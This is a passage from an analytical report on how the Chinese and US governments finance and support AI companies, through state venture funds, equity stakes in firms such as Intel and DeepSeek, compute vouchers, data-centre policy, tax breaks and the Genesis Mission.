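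Private funds cluster on China's rich coast, and some poorer provinces have almost none, whereas government funds are spread much more evenly. Companies with an investor from their own region later produced more software than companies with investors from elsewhere, although the two groups had looked alike beforehand. This held for both private and government funds, which suggests that local investors know things about a company that are not in its record.

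Of the 9,623 state-backed AI companies in the study, 5,508 (57%) had no recorded private venture investor. The other 4,115 had both state and private venture investors, and the state invested first in about 71% of them. The 71% is the study's best-known figure, but people seldom mention the 57% when they quote it.

Private investors were much more likely to follow a government fund into a company when the fund had bought shares directly than when it had invested through an intermediate fund. The difference was largest for companies with little software. Beraja and colleagues infer that private investors respond more to the officials' choice of company than to the money. That choice may show them which companies will fit future policy, which is valuable to know in a country where policy can decide whether a business succeeds or fails.

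These findings don't prove that state money caused the growth, and the economists present them as descriptive. Funds choose their companies, so good prospects could explain both the investment and the later success. The result on local investors makes this a serious concern, because it suggests that funds can spot promise that isn't visible in the data. A state shareholder may also help a company win government contracts, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the contracts from that of the money. Nor does the order of investment show that private investors follow government funds, which may come first simply because they tend to invest earlier in a company's life.

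Beraja and colleagues argue that the companies' performance conflicts with theories of corruption and wasted resources. It is evidence against the simplest version, in which the money disappears and nothing gets built. But a fund can overpay for a company that grows, and the study measures software, not profits. The economists also ask for more evidence on whether the innovation was worth the cost.

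Cheng, Xu and Yang provide stronger evidence of cause and effect. They reasoned that the 2014 reform had the largest effect in cities that had relied most on subsidies, so they compared those cities with others before and after it. For each extra percentage point in a city's earlier subsidy rate, government venture investment rose by 0.4%. Fewer companies started up in the more affected cities, but the new ones had more capital, and patents and citations increased. Private venture investment also rose.

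They compare buying shares with handing out subsidies, across all industries. The comparison supports the view that Chinese cities spent money better once they had to choose particular companies and share the losses, but it does not show that they did better than they would have by leaving investment to private investors. The reform also tightened local finances in other ways, which could have affected the number of new companies. Cheng and colleagues find that government funds prefer more mature companies with more capital, which is in some tension with the earlier study, where the companies looked weaker. Both findings may be right, since one concerns capital in every industry and the other concerns software output in AI.

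### Crowding, waste and price wars

When Beijing names a priority industry, provinces and cities rewrite the mandates of their funds to match, private fund managers invest in the same industry, and founders start companies in it. Wang gives humanoid robots as a recent example. The industry ministry issued guidelines for them in November 2023, and local governments soon had their own plans and funds. Within two years China had more than 150 manufacturers. In the first nine months of 2025, start-ups making robots and similar machines raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 funding rounds.

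By mid-2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch, China had at least 130 large language models, roughly 40% of the world's total, and many were nearly identical. The Chinese press called this rush the "Hundred Model War", and Robin Li, the head of Baidu, called it "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". Developers cut the price of using their models by more than 90%. Many later had to raise money at lower valuations, change their business or close.

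Some Chinese investors see a bubble, and point out that about 80,000 AI companies have dissolved or left the register in two years. But young companies often fail in any country, and 80,000 is less than 6% of the 1.4 million companies that matched Beraja's keywords. The comparison is rough because the two counts may define AI differently.

Guidance funds are more to blame for the robot boom than for the chatbot boom. The robot boom followed a ministry document and money from local funds. ChatGPT set off the chatbot boom before the national AI fund existed. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance also had plenty of their own money. Private investors herd without official encouragement too. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) compares today's AI boom with the American canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania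 of the 1840s and the dot-com boom, all of which ended in a market correction.

Wang partly defends the Chinese system, arguing that although overcapacity ruins investors, it also lowers prices, which helps the technology spread. Chinese entrepreneurs founded about 500 electric-car ventures between 2015 and 2019 with the help of subsidies and tax breaks. Roughly 400 closed once the subsidies began to shrink and competition intensified. Price wars left the remaining Chinese carmakers with costs low enough to compete abroad, and in 2025 BYD, a company older than those ventures, overtook Tesla as the world's largest seller of battery-electric cars. In AI, use of models on China's public clouds reached 536.7 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in the first half of 2025, nearly five times the figure for all of 2024.

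This defence is strongest if the aim is adoption and much weaker if the aim is a frontier model, because chips are scarce in China and each of the 130 models used some. The comparison with cars also makes the case for AI subsidies look stronger than it is. A foreigner who buys a Chinese car pays for it, but a foreign company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers may pay the developer nothing. Chinese taxpayers then bear part of the cost of a benefit that goes abroad. Starting from BYD's success also leaves out the cost of the 400 failures, which Wang does not estimate. Cheaper ways of running models would presumably have lowered prices somewhat without any subsidy.

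Xi Jinping has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition, and officials have drafted changes to the Pricing Law that would ban sales below cost. The planning agency has told local governments not to duplicate one another's projects. Many data centres stand idle, and the agency has made new ones harder to approve. In October 2026 the authorities warned against blind investment in AI. Wang reports that many in the industry doubt Beijing will do much to stop the overcapacity, because cheap AI helps it meet its adoption targets.

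### State shareholders in DeepSeek and Moonshot

By 2025, China had more than 1,800 government venture funds, known as guidance funds, but none was an early shareholder in DeepSeek, the country's best-known AI laboratory. The founder's hedge fund was still paying for everything that year, when DeepSeek released the model that "stunned the industry" (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). DeepSeek shows that a leading Chinese developer could do without guidance funds, but they may still be useful to other companies, since very few founders own a hedge fund.

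The state invested in DeepSeek later, on favorable terms. The national AI investment fund's stake of about 0.28% was worth around 1 billion yuan in July 2026. That estimate assumes DeepSeek was worth 350.88 billion yuan, a valuation implied by a stock-exchange filing from a luggage maker with an indirect stake. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports the filing (the title uses Singapore dollars). The fund thus supplied only about 2% of the money in the round, but it was the only outside investor with votes. It could also sell its shares at any time, whereas Tencent and other commercial investors had to hold theirs for five years. Fortune (2026) reports these terms, citing The Information.

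DeepSeek did not need the fund's billion, since its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had put in about twenty times as much himself. Fan and Li report that in July the company suspended its next funding round, partly because Liang was annoyed by online reports of his remarks to investors. It raised nearly $16 billion in October, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. If the AI fund bought no new shares in that round, its stake will have fallen to about 0.23%.

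Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, also has state shareholders. Cheng (2026), a reporter for the state-owned newspaper China Daily, named three in May: the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund, a fund under the Shanghai Guosheng Group, and China Mobile. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, adds that the national AI fund was the main investor in a July round that raised $3.5 billion and valued Moonshot at $35 billion. Park cites Bloomberg for the size of the round, but the fund's role needs confirmation, because the same article describes the fund as still negotiating to lead DeepSeek's first round, which had already closed with Liang as the largest investor.

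Park takes the investments as a sign that Beijing is building a group of frontier laboratories instead of choosing one winner. But state investors may simply want a share of companies that have already won. Either way, private investors took the early risk and the national fund came in when both companies were worth tens of billions of dollars, which is the reverse of the order Beraja and colleagues usually found. At that stage a small state shareholding adds little to a company's budget, but it can still give officials a vote and a reason to expect the company to respond to them. What DeepSeek received in return for its generous terms is not public, though official goodwill would be very useful to a company that needs scarce chips and plans to list its shares.

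### The American government as a shareholder

The US government bought its largest shareholding, a 9.9% stake in Intel, with money it had already promised as grants, so Congress did not have to approve any new spending. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside roughly $52 billion to support semiconductor manufacturing in the United States, and Intel was due to receive some of it. In August 2025 the Trump administration asked for shares in return, and the Commerce Department agreed to take 433.3 million of them at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion in all.

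Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, uses Intel's filings to describe the terms of the government's stake in the company. About two-thirds of the shares went to the Commerce Department at once. A third party holds the rest in escrow until Intel reaches milestones in a Pentagon chip programme. The government has no board seat and no special right to information, and it has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Under the new agreement, it also gave up rights from an earlier $2.2 billion grant, which had let it recover money and share in profits under certain conditions.

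By July 2026 the stake was worth $42 billion, nearly five times its purchase price. No budget document shows this unrealized gain, because federal rules record share purchases as spending and have little provision for recording returns. Selling a large block would push the share price down and could undermine the company the investment was meant to strengthen.

Whether the deal has worked depends on its purpose. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby notes that job creation was one aim of the CHIPS Act and that Intel has since shed about 15% of its workforce. If the aim was a stronger alternative to Taiwanese factories, Intel's share price is encouraging, though it reflects what investors expect, including further government help. *Understanding Federal Equity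 Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, judges that Intel is not yet competitive with Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Officials have involved themselves in Intel's business even though the government has no board seat. Mallaby cites a New York Times report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called technology leaders including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook and asked them to consider Intel when they next needed chips. Few companies could ignore such a request from the official who administers export controls. The calls may have helped Intel more than the government's money did, and may have hurt any supplier with a better product.

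The Intel deal is the largest of many. CFR's *Washington's Growing Portfolio* lists 30 that the government has announced since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion, a third of which is for Intel. The Commerce Department has 17 of the deals, the Defense Department seven, the Development Finance Corporation (which invests abroad) six and the Energy Department two. These counts add up to 32, presumably because two deals involve more than one agency. Some deals have only been announced. Roytburg describes nine investments in quantum computing, all made public in one week, as closer to outlines than to signed contracts.

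Little of this money is for AI models. In an earlier count by CFR, nine of 16 deals were in critical minerals such as rare earths. Others are in chips, nuclear power and quantum computing, which AI may depend on to varying degrees. CFR, Roytburg and CSIS describe no completed deals with developers of frontier models.

The government's investments are also small compared with private spending. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to figures Fortune reported in October. The total is about $740 billion. The government's $26.7 billion is 3.6% of that, or less than two weeks of the companies' spending. The comparison is inexact, because the government's figure covers about a year and a half of announced investments, mostly in mines and factories, while the companies' figure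 covers one year and goes largely into data centres. But the gap is so large that public share purchases cannot be the main source of funding for American AI.

Oversight has not kept up with the US government's share purchases. Only the Development Finance Corporation has clear legal authority to own shares, which Congress gave it for projects in developing countries. The government publishes no single list of its holdings, so the most complete list is the one kept by the Council on Foreign Relations. During the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, Congress created a special inspector general and an oversight panel for the rescue fund that bought shares in banks and carmakers.

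### The proposed stake in OpenAI

In June 2026 President Trump planned to meet AI companies to discuss giving the American public a share in firms such as OpenAI. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism for this existed. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that other AI companies do the same. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of July, nobody had released details of the White House's discussions.

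A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion at the $852 billion valuation investors gave the company in 2026. That is more than the combined announced value of the 30 deals on CFR's list, but it would not be an ordinary investment of public money, because OpenAI would be giving the shares away.

Altman's stated reason is that Americans should benefit from AI's success, which is also the reasoning behind several proposals to share AI wealth with citizens. Mallaby suspects a commercial motive. He thinks OpenAI is losing money and wants investors to believe, before its shares go on sale, that the government will give it contracts. His co-host Rebecca Patterson doubts that OpenAI is short of capital. Jonathan Hillman, who runs CFR's list, has reportedly called the idea closer to political insurance than to industrial policy. None of them can know Altman's reasons, but if either Mallaby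 or Hillman is right, OpenAI expects something valuable in return for the shares.

Hillman applies two tests to government shareholdings. The field must matter strategically, and private investors must be failing to fund it. Rare-earth mining passes both, since Chinese producers can undercut an American mine, which keeps investors away. Quantum computing is less clear. Mallaby pointed out that Google spends almost a billion dollars a year on it. Hillman replied that China still spends more than the United States, but that doesn't show a lack of private funding. OpenAI passes only the first test, as it has raised enormous sums privately and has several American competitors.

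A stake would also give the government a financial interest in its own decisions about AI. Suppose officials wanted to delay an OpenAI model for safety reasons, and the delay would cut the company's value by a tenth. The government's shares would lose more than $4 billion in value. If it delayed a model from Anthropic instead, its OpenAI shares might rise. Officials could ignore both effects, but Anthropic would have good reason to doubt that they had. Taking 5% of every large developer would remove the incentive to favour one company, but the government would then lose money whenever it slowed the whole industry.

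### Grants, loans or shares

An invented example shows why governments are drawn to buying shares. A government puts $100 million into each of ten young companies. Seven fail, two survive without growing, and one becomes 20 times as valuable. If the money is a loan, each surviving company repays it with $50 million of interest. The table shows what the government gets back, in millions of dollars.

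| | Grants | Loans | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven failures | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two survivors | 0 | 300 | 200 |
| One great success | 0 | 150 | 2,000 |
| Total from 1,000 invested | 0 | 450 | 2,200 |

Only shares make a profit here, and all of that profit comes from one company. If that company had only tripled in value, shares would have returned 500 million, hardly more than loans did. The government must also sell its shares at the right time to receive anything.

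A government that lends to a company bears the whole loss if the company fails but earns only interest if it succeeds. The American government has experienced both outcomes. The Energy Department guaranteed a loan to the solar company Solyndra, which failed, and under a separate programme lent money to Tesla, which became one of the most valuable companies in the world. CSIS notes that Republicans used Solyndra's failure against the Obama administration and ignored Tesla's success. Loans suit projects such as power stations, which have steady income and assets to seize if payments stop, but they suit young AI companies badly because those may have neither.

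Grants are better for work whose benefits a company cannot keep to itself, such as safety research. They also leave the government with no shares to protect when it regulates the recipient. Grant terms can give taxpayers a share of the profit, which addresses the usual complaint that they take the risk and get nothing back. Intel's earlier grant had a profit-sharing clause until the share deal removed it. When the government rescued Chrysler in 1980, it took warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, and made a good profit on them.

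According to CSIS, government shareholdings can also supply long-term capital to companies whose foreign rivals have state support, and may reassure private investors. But CSIS warns of political interference and of favours for well-connected companies. Chinese founders seem to share the worry about interference. Cheng and colleagues cite a field experiment by other economists in which companies often resisted investors with state ties because such investors tend to interfere in management. If the most capable founders are the most likely to refuse, a state fund will have to choose among the rest.

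The terms of an investment often matter more than whether it is called a grant or a share purchase. A Chinese share purchase with a buyback clause can leave a founder in debt, while the American shares in Intel came with fewer obligations than the grant they replaced. The terms least often settled in advance are those for selling the shares. The US government bought shares in General Motors and the insurer AIG during the 2008 crisis to keep them from failing, and had sold both holdings by about 2013. Hillman says that officials now spend most of their effort on choosing investments and very little on how to exit them. A government that buys shares because private investors are missing could write into the contract that it will sell once they return. Under that rule, it may already be time to sell some of the Intel shares.

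## Supplying compute, electricity, data and research facilities

A government can lower an AI company's costs without owning a stake in it. The government can build data centres and rent out the chips, pay part of the company's rental bill, provide cheap electricity, open public data and laboratories, or collect less tax. China does more of the building and paying itself, while the United States mostly tries to remove obstacles for private builders. As a result, some Chinese data centres have too few customers, and American companies with plenty of customers are waiting for grid connections.

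### China's national computing network

In 2022 Beijing launched a plan called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". Energy-intensive work that can wait, such as training a model, was meant to go to data centres in the west, where wind and solar power is cheap. Work that needs an instant answer would stay in the east, where most customers are. Some western solar projects sell power for as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, against up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, a commentary from an Australian security think tank.

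The plan has grown into a national computing network, which is meant to let a company in one province rent chips in another. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) describes eight hubs, ten clusters of data centres and three zones where planners coordinate computing with power supply. The marketplace is a national platform with more than 200 sellers and over 10,000 business users. The user count is a weak measure of success because a company can sign up without renting anything.

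State-owned companies build much of China's AI computing infrastructure. In February 2026 the official who supervises the central government's enterprises told them to become key providers of AI computing, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026). China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that China Mobile is building data-centre parks that will draw about a gigawatt each. A Reuters investigation carried by Malay Mail (2025) found that the three state telecoms companies were also helping the industry ministry design a platform to sell spare computing capacity from all providers. If the telecoms companies run the platform, they will manage a market in which they compete with private cloud companies.

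China's AI computing capacity was about 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). One EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations per second. By the end of September 2026, capacity had reached 2,592 EFLOPS, 146% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). Fifty-two sites had more than 10,000 AI chips each. An official at a November conference expected nearly 10,000 EFLOPS by 2030, which would take growth of only about 37% a year.

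These totals measure the chips' maximum capacity rather than their actual use. They cover the whole country, including private facilities, so the state is not responsible for all of the growth. Private computing companies have invested more than 200 billion yuan in Inner Mongolia alone, where green power costs about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour and data reaches Beijing within five milliseconds. By Reuters' count of procurement documents, state spending on computing centres across China was 24.7 billion yuan in 2024, ten times the 2023 figure.

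### How much of it stands idle

In July 2025 four people in the industry told Reuters that Chinese computing centres were running at around 20 to 30% of capacity. Local governments and investors had built them expecting government offices and state-owned firms to be customers. Over the previous 18 months more than 100 projects had been cancelled, compared with 11 in all of 2023. A year later the industry ministry put the national utilisation rate at 71.4% (Xinhua, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, 2026).

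Both figures could be right. If about 16% of all capacity ran at 25% and the rest at 80%, the national average would be 71.4%. The Strategist applies the lower range only to some western centres. Demand may also have caught up during the year, and the two figures may define use differently, since a rented chip is not always working. The ministry has a reason to prefer a high number, and the Reuters sources were anonymous. The safest conclusion is that idle capacity is a serious problem in particular places, and that 20 to 30% was never an established national average.

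Idle chips are expensive because most of a data centre's costs are fixed. For example, a centre might cost its owner 100 million yuan a year in loan payments, staff and equipment depreciation regardless of use, plus 20 million yuan in electricity if it ran at full capacity.

| | Used 70% of the time | Used 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Useful hours a year | 6,132 | 2,190 |
| Fixed cost per useful hour | 16,308 yuan | 45,662 yuan |
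| Fixed cost plus electricity | 18,591 yuan | 47,945 yuan |

On fixed costs alone, an hour of useful work costs 2.8 times as much in the emptier centre. Including electricity lowers the ratio to 2.6, because an idle chip uses less power. If the electricity in the table costs 0.43 yuan per kilowatt-hour, moving west and paying 0.19 yuan would save about 1,270 yuan per useful hour, while low use adds more than 29,000 yuan. A western centre is worth building if it will be about as busy as an eastern one, but not if cheap power is its only advantage.

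Chinese companies complain of a shortage of chips while these centres are half empty. Part of the reason is that many centres mix Nvidia chips with Huawei's Ascend and other domestic ones, which run different software, so an operator cannot easily combine them for one large job. Some centres are in remote places without enough fibre-optic cable or skilled staff. The best chips are often elsewhere. OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups*, which summarises a Financial Times report, cites two employees who said Alibaba's cloud business had given most of its advanced chips to other parts of Alibaba. American limits on chip sales to China make it harder to replace chips that end up in the wrong place.

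The Strategist also blames the delay in sending data across the country. This delay matters for financial trading, but much less for a chatbot, which may take several seconds to write an answer anyway. Distance is therefore a weaker argument against western centres than poor cables and unsuitable chips.

Beijing has responded by setting conditions on new construction. The planning agency has barred local governments from small computing projects and, according to a person familiar with the matter, wants a signed purchase agreement and a minimum rate of use before a project goes ahead. The official standard is at least 60% use, and cities whose existing centres run below 50% may not add large new ones. The purchase agreement is the better test because it commits a customer to pay, whereas a local official risks nothing by forecasting demand. It would still be a weak test if the customer were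 another state-owned company under orders to buy.

### Compute vouchers

Chinese cities also subsidise companies that rent AI chips, through *compute vouchers* (算力券) that refund part of the rental cost. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, puts the usual subsidy at 10 to 30% of a purchase, capped at 1 to 10 million yuan a year depending on the place. Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan for vouchers in July 2025 and pays up to 30% of the rental cost, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025).

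The rules of Beijing's southern development zone, known as E-Town, show how a scheme works in detail. Beijing E-Town's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026), the official guide for applicants, contains these terms:

- The zone offers 100 million yuan a year. It refunds up to 30% of the rent for AI chips, and no organisation can receive more than 20 million yuan in a calendar year.
- Applicants must operate within the zone's 225 square kilometres and have fixed premises there. They must have had no major administrative penalty or criminal record in the past three years.
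- They must use the chips to train or apply AI models and rent them from an unrelated company. Storage, networking and security services do not count.
- For chips used from January to June 2026, companies could apply between 31 August and 20 September. Experts and an outside auditor then check the contracts, invoices and payments.

A start-up that spends 10 million yuan on chips can get back 3 million, or 30%. Refunds are capped at 20 million yuan, so a company that spends 200 million gets back only 10%. Five companies at the cap would use up the whole year's budget. Vouchers therefore suit small companies and those adapting existing models, but make little difference to the cost of training a frontier model.

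The ban on renting from related companies stops a firm from renting chips from its own subsidiary at an inflated price and collecting the subsidy. But applicants must pay first, and a company that paid its rent in January would get nothing back until September at the earliest. That delay is hard on the start-ups that most need the money. E-Town has since tried a quicker method for a related subsidy. According to Beijing E-Town (2026), companies that buy access to finished AI models through a new platform receive up to 65% off immediately.

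Vouchers help with cost but not with scarcity, the analyst Charlie Chai told the Financial Times. If the supply of good chips is fixed, subsidising the companies that rent them may raise the rent, and part of the money then goes to the cloud companies. Vouchers work best where chips stand idle, because an extra customer then costs the owner little. E-Town's guide does not require companies to rent from underused centres, so its money could be spent at a data centre that is already full.

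In the RAND study *China’s evolving industrial policy for AI*, Chan, Smith and colleagues expect subsidised compute to speed up China's progress but say chips reach companies inefficiently. They credit private technology firms with most of the industry's growth.

### Electricity, data and laboratories in China

Electricity is not China's main constraint. The Strategist puts data centres' share of the country's power use at only 1.68%, and it may reach 3% by 2030. China has used some of its surplus power to make up for weaker chips. In November 2025 it began cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that run on domestic chips, which need more power for the same work. The Strategist takes the discount as a further sign of weak demand. But the chips' higher power use explains the discount well enough, and it also encourages data centres to switch to Chinese suppliers.

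Guizhou, long a showcase for data centres in western China, has not made a profit on them despite cheap electricity and heavy subsidies. Xi Jinping has asked whether every province needs to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

Public data could be a cheaper form of help, because many companies can use the same weather record or map. In 2024 China's central authorities told government bodies to open more of their data and to let approved operators turn it into commercial products. However, an operator with exclusive rights may charge AI companies for data that taxpayers have already paid to collect.

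State-backed laboratories supply trained people and published research. Zhipu, for example, grew out of a group at Tsinghua, a public university. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published open-weight models and large sets of training text that any company can download. This support helps companies that officials would not have picked, but foreign companies can use it too.

### Permits, land and power in the United States

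American developers can usually pay for their own data centres, so the federal government mostly helps them build faster. An executive order of July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, as well as the power lines and other equipment that serve them. It directs agencies to exempt more of these projects from long environmental reviews and to offer federal land for them.

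The Energy Department chose four of its own sites that month, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. They have space, security and, in some cases, existing power connections. Even though the government already owned the land, it took about a year to choose a developer for the South Carolina site, Savannah River. *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, reports that the department picked the contractor Amentum for a data centre and energy project there.

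Faster federal permits give data centres limited help because most are built on private land, where a city or county controls zoning, and state regulators and the local utility decide how to supply the power. A company can build a data centre in about two years, but a new long-distance power line can take ten. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked the federal grid regulator for rules to connect customers larger than 20 megawatts faster. The energy department has also ordered some old coal-fired power stations to stay open, but neither measure adds power lines.

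Other electricity customers may pay for the shortage. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to secure enough power stations. The auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $329 for 2026–27, and PJM's independent monitor attributed much of the rise to data centres. Households help cover that cost through their bills, whether or not they use AI.

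This is one reason residents oppose data centres. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre after residents objected to its demand for water and electricity. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Most were delayed rather than blocked. If the federal government wants more data centres, it could do more to reduce opposition by making developers pay for the grid upgrades they need than by shortening another environmental review.

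### What the tax break is worth

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of July 2025, lets companies deduct the full cost of servers and other equipment in the year they start using them. It also restored the immediate deduction of costs for research done in the United States, including researchers' pay. Companies must still deduct the cost of research done abroad over 15 years.

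The gain comes mostly from timing. Suppose a profitable company buys $1 billion of servers and pays tax at the federal rate of 21%. Deducting the full price saves it $210 million in tax, whether it takes the deduction at once or over several years. If it spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $42 million a year, beginning now. At an interest rate of 8%, those savings are worth about $181 million today. Deducting everything at once is therefore worth $29 million more, or just under 3% of the price of the servers.

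That is a much lower rate than the 30% in E-Town, but the tax break has no ceiling. A company that buys $100 billion of equipment gains nearly $3 billion, while E-Town would pay it at most 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million. The two policies favour different companies. A young developer without profits has no tax to reduce, so it must save the deduction for later years, while Alphabet or Microsoft can use it at once. The tax break also rewards large companies for buying equipment they would have bought anyway. But officials do not have to guess where demand will be, and the company bears most of the loss if its servers stand idle.

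### What the Genesis Mission set up

The Genesis Mission is the main American programme for sharing public research facilities with AI companies. President Trump created it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order puts the energy secretary in charge of building a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific data and AI models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* lists the mission's six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors.

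In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. Its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) describes them as memorandums of understanding, which normally record an intention to cooperate without committing anyone to a payment. The signatories had expressed interest or already had projects with the department. The announcement includes no prices or ownership rules, but in it the department promises that products made for the mission will not depend on one type of computing system.

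According to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, companies that join the mission's consortium are expected to contribute computing power, use of their models, expertise or other help, and in return benefit from the department's data, specialists and facilities. IFP warns that the public benefits only if government scientists can use the companies' resources and learn from them. If the government simply hands over money, data and expertise, the companies benefit instead.

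The companies probably want data most. The department's new AI machines, Lux at Oak Ridge and Equinox at Argonne, have about 10,000 chips each, which Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, calls modest. At least 52 Chinese sites have more, although their chips may be slower. But no company could buy the records of a particle accelerator or a nuclear laboratory on the open market. One project would also train models on sensitive medical data, including veterans' health records and genetic data, so the rules on who may see the data and who keeps the trained model could be worth more than any grant.

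### How much of the Genesis money is new

In July 2026 the US government announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" to the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists more than a dozen agencies and their research challenges, but not how the money is divided. The American Institute of Physics' newsletter reported some of the amounts, and later announcements added others.

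| Source | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, research awards of July 2026 | over $250 million | From the department's own budget |
| Defense Department, fiscal year 2026 | over $200 million | "On track" to commit |
| Defense Department, fiscal year 2027 | over $1.3 billion | For a year whose budget Congress had not yet passed |
| NASA, over the next few years | over $100 million | Its administrator's estimate |
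| Partners, announced July 2026 | over $800 million | Computing credits, models, expertise and some cash |
| Eleven companies, announced October 2026 | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing credits |

The four federal items total about $1.85 billion, roughly 37% of the announced amount. The Defense Department's plan for the following year makes up 70% of that $1.85 billion. More than $3 billion remains unexplained. Some of it may be older awards, since the Energy Department had already granted $320 million in December 2025, largely to its own laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*).

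Much of the Energy Department's share was not new money. IFP found that most of the $320 million, and most of a further $294 million call for projects, came from the department's regular budget. Lockwood says the $320 million included $79 million for a scientific computing programme and $16 million for a fusion facility, both older than the mission. He believes the $294 million came from the research budgets of other offices, whose scientists then had to compete to win it back. Darío Gil, who heads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

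The clearest new money is $265 million from the 2025 tax and spending law, with $150 million for civilian research and $115 million for the agency that looks after nuclear weapons. The administration also asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum technology that would support the mission, but the House signalled that it would not provide the money. Relabelled money does not add to the country's research spending, though it can still do some good if it goes to better projects. Ministers and legislators should leave it out when they compare the country's budget with a rival's.

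The companies' contributions do not belong in a federal total. Nvidia pledged $1 billion in October, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. The October and July totals may overlap. A credit with a face value of $100 also costs the company less than $100 to provide, especially if its servers would otherwise be idle. Credits may also bring in business, since a laboratory that has built its software around one company's cloud will find it hard to leave. Of Microsoft's $60 million, $40 million is for computing and AI credits over three years, and $20 million pays for engineering and for helping users adopt the services, according to Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*.

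The first 278 projects involve 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 national laboratories. The largest, on AI and nuclear energy, receives $60 million over three years, about a fifth of the money. In October the Department of Energy announced another $159 million in awards (Graham 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). Applicants for the larger grants had to include a private partner. Lockwood notes that the partner had to sign a binding letter of commitment, which is much firmer than the memorandums of 2025.

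It is too early to judge the mission's scientific results, and a doubling of national productivity would be almost impossible to attribute to one programme. IFP criticises the department for spreading its effort over 26 challenges, when the Manhattan Project, to which the order compares the mission, had one goal. Some of the challenges have targets that an outsider could check. The nuclear energy challenge, for example, is meant to double the speed of reactor construction and cut reactors' operating costs by more than half.

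## Using government purchases to support and steer companies

A government can also support an AI company by buying its products. A subsidy pays for a data centre or a training run whether or not anyone needs the result, but a contract pays for something that an office or an army means to use, so officials find out fairly soon whether it works. A contract becomes more like a subsidy if the government overpays. If a ministry spends 12 million yuan on a service worth 10 million, the extra 2 million is effectively a subsidy.

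A government contract can bring a company more than revenue. Some government customers hold data that no private customer has, such as police video or tax records. Some also carry out security checks, and a bank may trust a supplier more if it has passed them. In return, the buyer sets conditions, as Zhipu's did by requiring domestic chips. A company may accept such terms from a big customer even if it would lobby hard against a law that imposed them.

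### Police video and facial recognition

The best evidence on the value of government data concerns an earlier generation of AI. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied companies across China's facial-recognition industry and their contracts with police agencies. They classified contracts as "data-rich" or "data-scarce" by how much surveillance video each agency could collect.

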